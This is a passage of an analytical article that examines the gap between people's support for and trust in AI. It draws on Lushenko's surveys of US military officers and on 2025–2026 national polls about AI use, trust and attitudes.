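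The 2023 study's first experiment offers a rough test of this kind because it randomly varied accuracy. A more accurate system should have larger benefits, smaller risks, and be a better substitute for human work. Increasing accuracy from 85% to 99% raised support and trust by similar amounts, so the gap grew by only 0.02 of a step. If people support AI more than they trust it because they find it useful, making it much more useful should have widened the gap by more than that.

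## Later evidence from military officers and national polls

To check whether the gap exists outside the 2022 sample, researchers need to ask the same people whether they support an AI system and whether they trust it. Only one later survey seems to have done this, and Paul Lushenko, who co-wrote the original paper, ran it. National pollsters have collected far more data since 2025, but they mostly ask whether people trust and use AI, which compares trust with use rather than with support.

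### A survey of military officers

In October 2023 Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army War College in Pennsylvania and the US Naval War College in Rhode Island, where the military educates many of its future generals and admirals. Each officer read a randomly assigned scenario and rated their trust and support from 1 to 5, Lushenko reported in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2023). Four of the scenarios varied both the level of the decisions (tactical ones on the battlefield or strategic ones about the whole war) and who had oversight.

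| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Tactical decisions** | Centaur warfare | Minotaur warfare |
| **Strategic decisions** | Mosaic warfare | Singleton warfare |

In centaur warfare, a commander might use AI to help destroy an enemy arms cache. In minotaur warfare, AI directs people, such as soldiers on patrol. In mosaic warfare, people control strategy while AI predicts the enemy's moves and suggests plans. In singleton warfare, AI has great freedom to shape strategy. A fifth group, the baseline, read a scenario that specified neither feature.

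Singleton warfare lowered trust by 18.8% and support by 18.3% compared with the baseline. Mosaic warfare lowered trust by 10.5%. Officers supported minotaur warfare more than the other three types, and they supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko writes that the trust paradox "relates mostly to minotaur warfare".

This only partly confirms the 2022 result, in which the gap was about the same for every use of AI and every degree of autonomy. The difference between officers and the public may be real. Lushenko cites an argument that robots will make excellent fighters but poor strategists, and an officer who agrees might want a machine that picks targets faster than the enemy can, while doubting that it will always pick the right ones. But the article includes no test of whether the gap was larger for minotaur warfare than for the other types, and the text gives the statistical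 significance of the minotaur gap but not its size.

The groups may also have been very small. Another survey Lushenko ran at the same two colleges in the same month produced nearly 100 usable responses. If this survey was about as large, each of its five groups had only about 20 officers, and a few unusual answers could determine which scenario had the largest gap.

Lushenko calls the officers a convenience sample, meaning he surveyed people he could reach. As with the volunteers in the 2022 survey, this way of sampling matters less for comparisons between scenarios than for the gap between support and trust within one scenario.

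### Why officers might support AI they don't trust

Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept forms of warfare against their own preferences. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with the philosophers Rob Sparrow and Adam Henschke, he said that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust". He attributed this to military leaders repeatedly telling them that AI will transform war.

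That is plausible, since officers have careers in an organisation that has already decided to adopt AI. It would also mean that the officers' gap has a different cause from the public's, because ordinary Americans are not obliged to approve of AI surgery. The survey did not test the idea, but Lushenko could have done so by telling half the officers that their service's leaders backed the technology and the other half that the leaders were divided. If obligation causes the gap, it should be wider in the first group.

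The survey produced some evidence on the fear of missing out, one of the five explanations in the 2023 paper. Officers who believed that other countries' use of military AI forces the United States to adopt it tended to trust the technology more. Officers who thought the country had a moral obligation to use it tended to both trust and support it more. Because these beliefs go with higher trust, they don't obviously explain why trust lags behind support.

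More educated officers trusted military AI less, whereas more educated members of the public in the 2022 sample had given AI slightly higher ratings. War college students all have years of education and experience, so education may reflect quite different kinds of knowledge in the two groups.

### Surveys that measured only trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the other October 2023 survey. It was a conjoint experiment like the first one in the 2023 paper, but with nine features instead of four, and each officer rated nine descriptions. Lushenko asked only about trust, so the results cannot show whether support was higher than trust.

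On the 0-to-1 scale, officers' average trust was 0.59 for the least precise systems, 0.62 for the middle level and 0.70 for the most precise. Of the averages Lushenko gives in the text, only the 0.47 for systems that caused the most civilian deaths is below the midpoint of 0.5. Yet in the *Bulletin* article he describes officers as "generally distrusting" of AI weapons. The extra details in the conjoint descriptions may have reassured people, as they may have done for content moderation in the 2023 study. Either way, it would be too strong to conclude from the two surveys together that officers use weapons they distrust.

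Some of the features that affected the public's trust also affected officers' trust. Going from the lowest to the highest precision raised officers' trust by 0.11, or about 0.44 of a step on a five-point scale, compared with 0.37 of a step for the public. Officers also trusted systems under mixed control more than fully autonomous or manually operated ones. The 2022 data did not show this preference among the public. Officers trusted AI more under international rules than under none, while regulation made no detectable difference to the public's trust. Raising civilian deaths from the lowest level to the highest had by far the largest effect on officers, lowering their trust by 0.31.

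The experiment came close to testing the fear of missing out, because its descriptions randomly varied which other country had adopted the technology, including China and Russia. This made no meaningful difference to officers' trust. If the fear of falling behind raises support without changing trust, it would widen the gap between them. The result is consistent with the part about trust, but testing the part about support would require a question about support.

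One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but then accepted that AI is a big part of the future. Many people in the original survey probably thought the same way when they rated their support higher than their trust.

Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets in November 2023. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he reports that the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. Usefulness seems to have made up for inaccuracy in the cadets' trust ratings, which is another reason to doubt that usefulness affects only support.

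*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Finnish researchers, surveyed Finnish general staff students in 2023 and 2025. It found strong support for using AI in demanding military tasks as long as humans stayed involved in the decisions. The surveys were meant to measure how acceptable officers found AI, which is closer to support than to trust.

No independent research team appears to have repeated the comparison between support and trust. The finding therefore rests on one sample of the public and one of officers, and Lushenko was involved in both studies. It is unclear whether the gap would appear with different questions, in another country or after several years of chatbot use, though the lack of replication is no reason to suspect the 2022 data.

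A survey Lushenko described in the podcast suggests that such gaps may not be limited to AI. He asked US Army chaplains about drone strikes and found what he called a "legitimacy paradox", in which their support for a strike was lower than their rating of its legitimacy. This fits the possibility, raised by the first experiment, that the AI trust paradox is partly a difference between two words.

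### What national polls compare

In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 American adults how often they could trust information generated by AI. Only 21% answered "most of the time" or "almost all of the time", while 49% said "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever". Yet 51% had used AI to research a topic they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. The share who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%.

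Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called the contradiction between use and trust "striking". It resembles the trust paradox, but with use in place of support. The applications also differ, so someone might use a chatbot to look up a recipe but oppose police surveillance, or doubt a chatbot's facts but trust a surgical robot.

Using a source that one trusts only some of the time is also not obviously contradictory. Many people read newspapers that way. Someone who checks what a chatbot tells them can get a lot out of it without trusting it very often, and this is probably the right attitude toward a fallible source.

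If 51% of adults have used AI for research and 76% trust its information only sometimes or hardly ever, then at least 27% (51 + 76 − 100) must belong to both groups. But the totals don't require any overlap between adults who have used AI for research and those who hardly ever trust it, because the 27% who hardly ever trust it could be the same people as the 27% who have never used it.

### How many people use AI they don't trust?

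NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) gives a better answer because it breaks down trust by how often people use AI. In November 2025, NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 adults how much they trusted information provided by AI. Half had "some" or "a lot" of trust, and half had "not much" or none. The last column below multiplies the two before it to estimate how many adults were in each group and had little or no trust.

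| Personal use of AI | Share of all adults | Little or no trust, within this group | Little or no trust, as a share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 20% | 4% |
| Weekly | 16% | 26% | 4% |
| Occasional | 26% | 47% | 12% |
| Never | 38% | 80% | 30% |

About a fifth of American adults used AI in their personal lives despite having little or no trust in its information. They made up about a third of all users, and most of them used it only occasionally. As the 2023 paper's introduction says, people do use AI they don't trust, but a larger group, about three in ten adults, neither trusted AI much nor used it.

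NORC concludes that trust and use reinforce each other, but its data cannot establish that. People who already trust AI may be more willing to try it, and both trust and use are higher among people with more education. In Quinnipiac's national polls, use of AI for research rose by 14 percentage points, while the share of people who trusted AI most or almost all of the time went from 22% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025) to 21% a year later. If using AI built much trust, that share should probably have risen too.

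### How much the wording matters

A US Census Bureau survey found much lower trust. The Bureau surveyed about 30,000 households in June 2025, according to its *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026). *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), a summary of the results by USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government data, reports that 35% of households use AI to find information and 14% of people trust that information.

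Those two percentages have different bases. The first is the share of all adults who said someone in their household had used AI to find information in the previous two months. The second is the share who trusted such information among the 57% of adults who reported any household use of AI. Those who trusted it would be about 8% of all adults. Some of the 57% may never have used AI themselves, because the user could have been someone else in the household.

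In NORC's survey, about two-thirds of personal users had some or a lot of trust in AI's information. The gap between this figure and the 14% from five months earlier doesn't measure a rise in trust among users, because agreeing that one trusts the information takes more trust than having "some" trust in it, and the two surveys counted users differently.

Question wording can therefore change measured trust by tens of percentage points. The 2022 gap was too small to detect by comparing a trust figure from one poll with a support or use figure from another.

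### Use is rising while opinions of AI are mostly negative

Other pollsters have also recorded rising use. The Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the question in between. The AP-NORC polling centre (2026) found that daily chatbot use rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in summer 2026. Pew's figure for daily use was 24%, so the trend within each series is more informative than any single level.

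Over the same period, Americans remained pessimistic about what AI will do to society. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected a negative effect over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. AP-NORC found that 52% expected more harm than good over the next decade, while 14% expected more good than harm. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in a year. In October 2026, 64% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

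Other measures held steady or improved. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 52% of people were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier. In AP-NORC's surveys, confidence in AI's information had improved somewhat since 2024, although 49% of adults still had little or none.

Many people who use AI are pessimistic about it. NORC's figures imply that nearly half of those who used AI in their personal lives expected it to make society worse. Daily users were more hopeful, with 66% expecting it to make society better and 31% worse. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that even among heavy users, 34% were negative about AI and 23% were positive, but its survey also let people say that the good and bad were equal, and 38% of heavy users did.

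People can have ordinary reasons to use something they expect to be bad for society. In Pew's survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. A translator might use AI to finish her work sooner and still fear that it will put translators out of business. Refusing to use it would make her work slower and do almost nothing to slow AI down.

Some AI use isn't much of a choice either. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about 55% of workers had used AI on the job by March 2026, and some of them presumably did so because an employer expected it. Among adults reporting household use in the Census Bureau's earlier survey, only 21.6% felt they controlled when they were using AI. Rising use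 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that people are willing to use AI, and even weaker evidence that they support it.

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 36% of adults supported the military using AI to select targets and 51% opposed it. For surveillance, 45% supported its use and 44% opposed it. In the 2022 survey, average support for AI in armed drones was above the midpoint of the scale. Opinion may have become less favorable since then, but differences between the surveys could also explain the gap. Respondents in 2022 were volunteers recruited online who were told that the system was right at least 85% of the time, while Quinnipiac interviewed a random sample by telephone.

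The age pattern also differed. In 2022, older people rated AI lower on average across all five uses. In 2026, the youngest adults, born from 1997 to 2008, opposed AI target selection the most, by 69% to 24%, while the oldest, born before 1946, supported it by 47% to 32%. In Pew's polling, adults under 30 were also the most likely to expect AI to harm society, although younger adults use chatbots the most.

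Quinnipiac's only trust question was about AI-generated information. If the poll had also asked people whether they trusted the military to use AI to choose targets, it could have provided the first independent test of the gap in a random sample of Americans.
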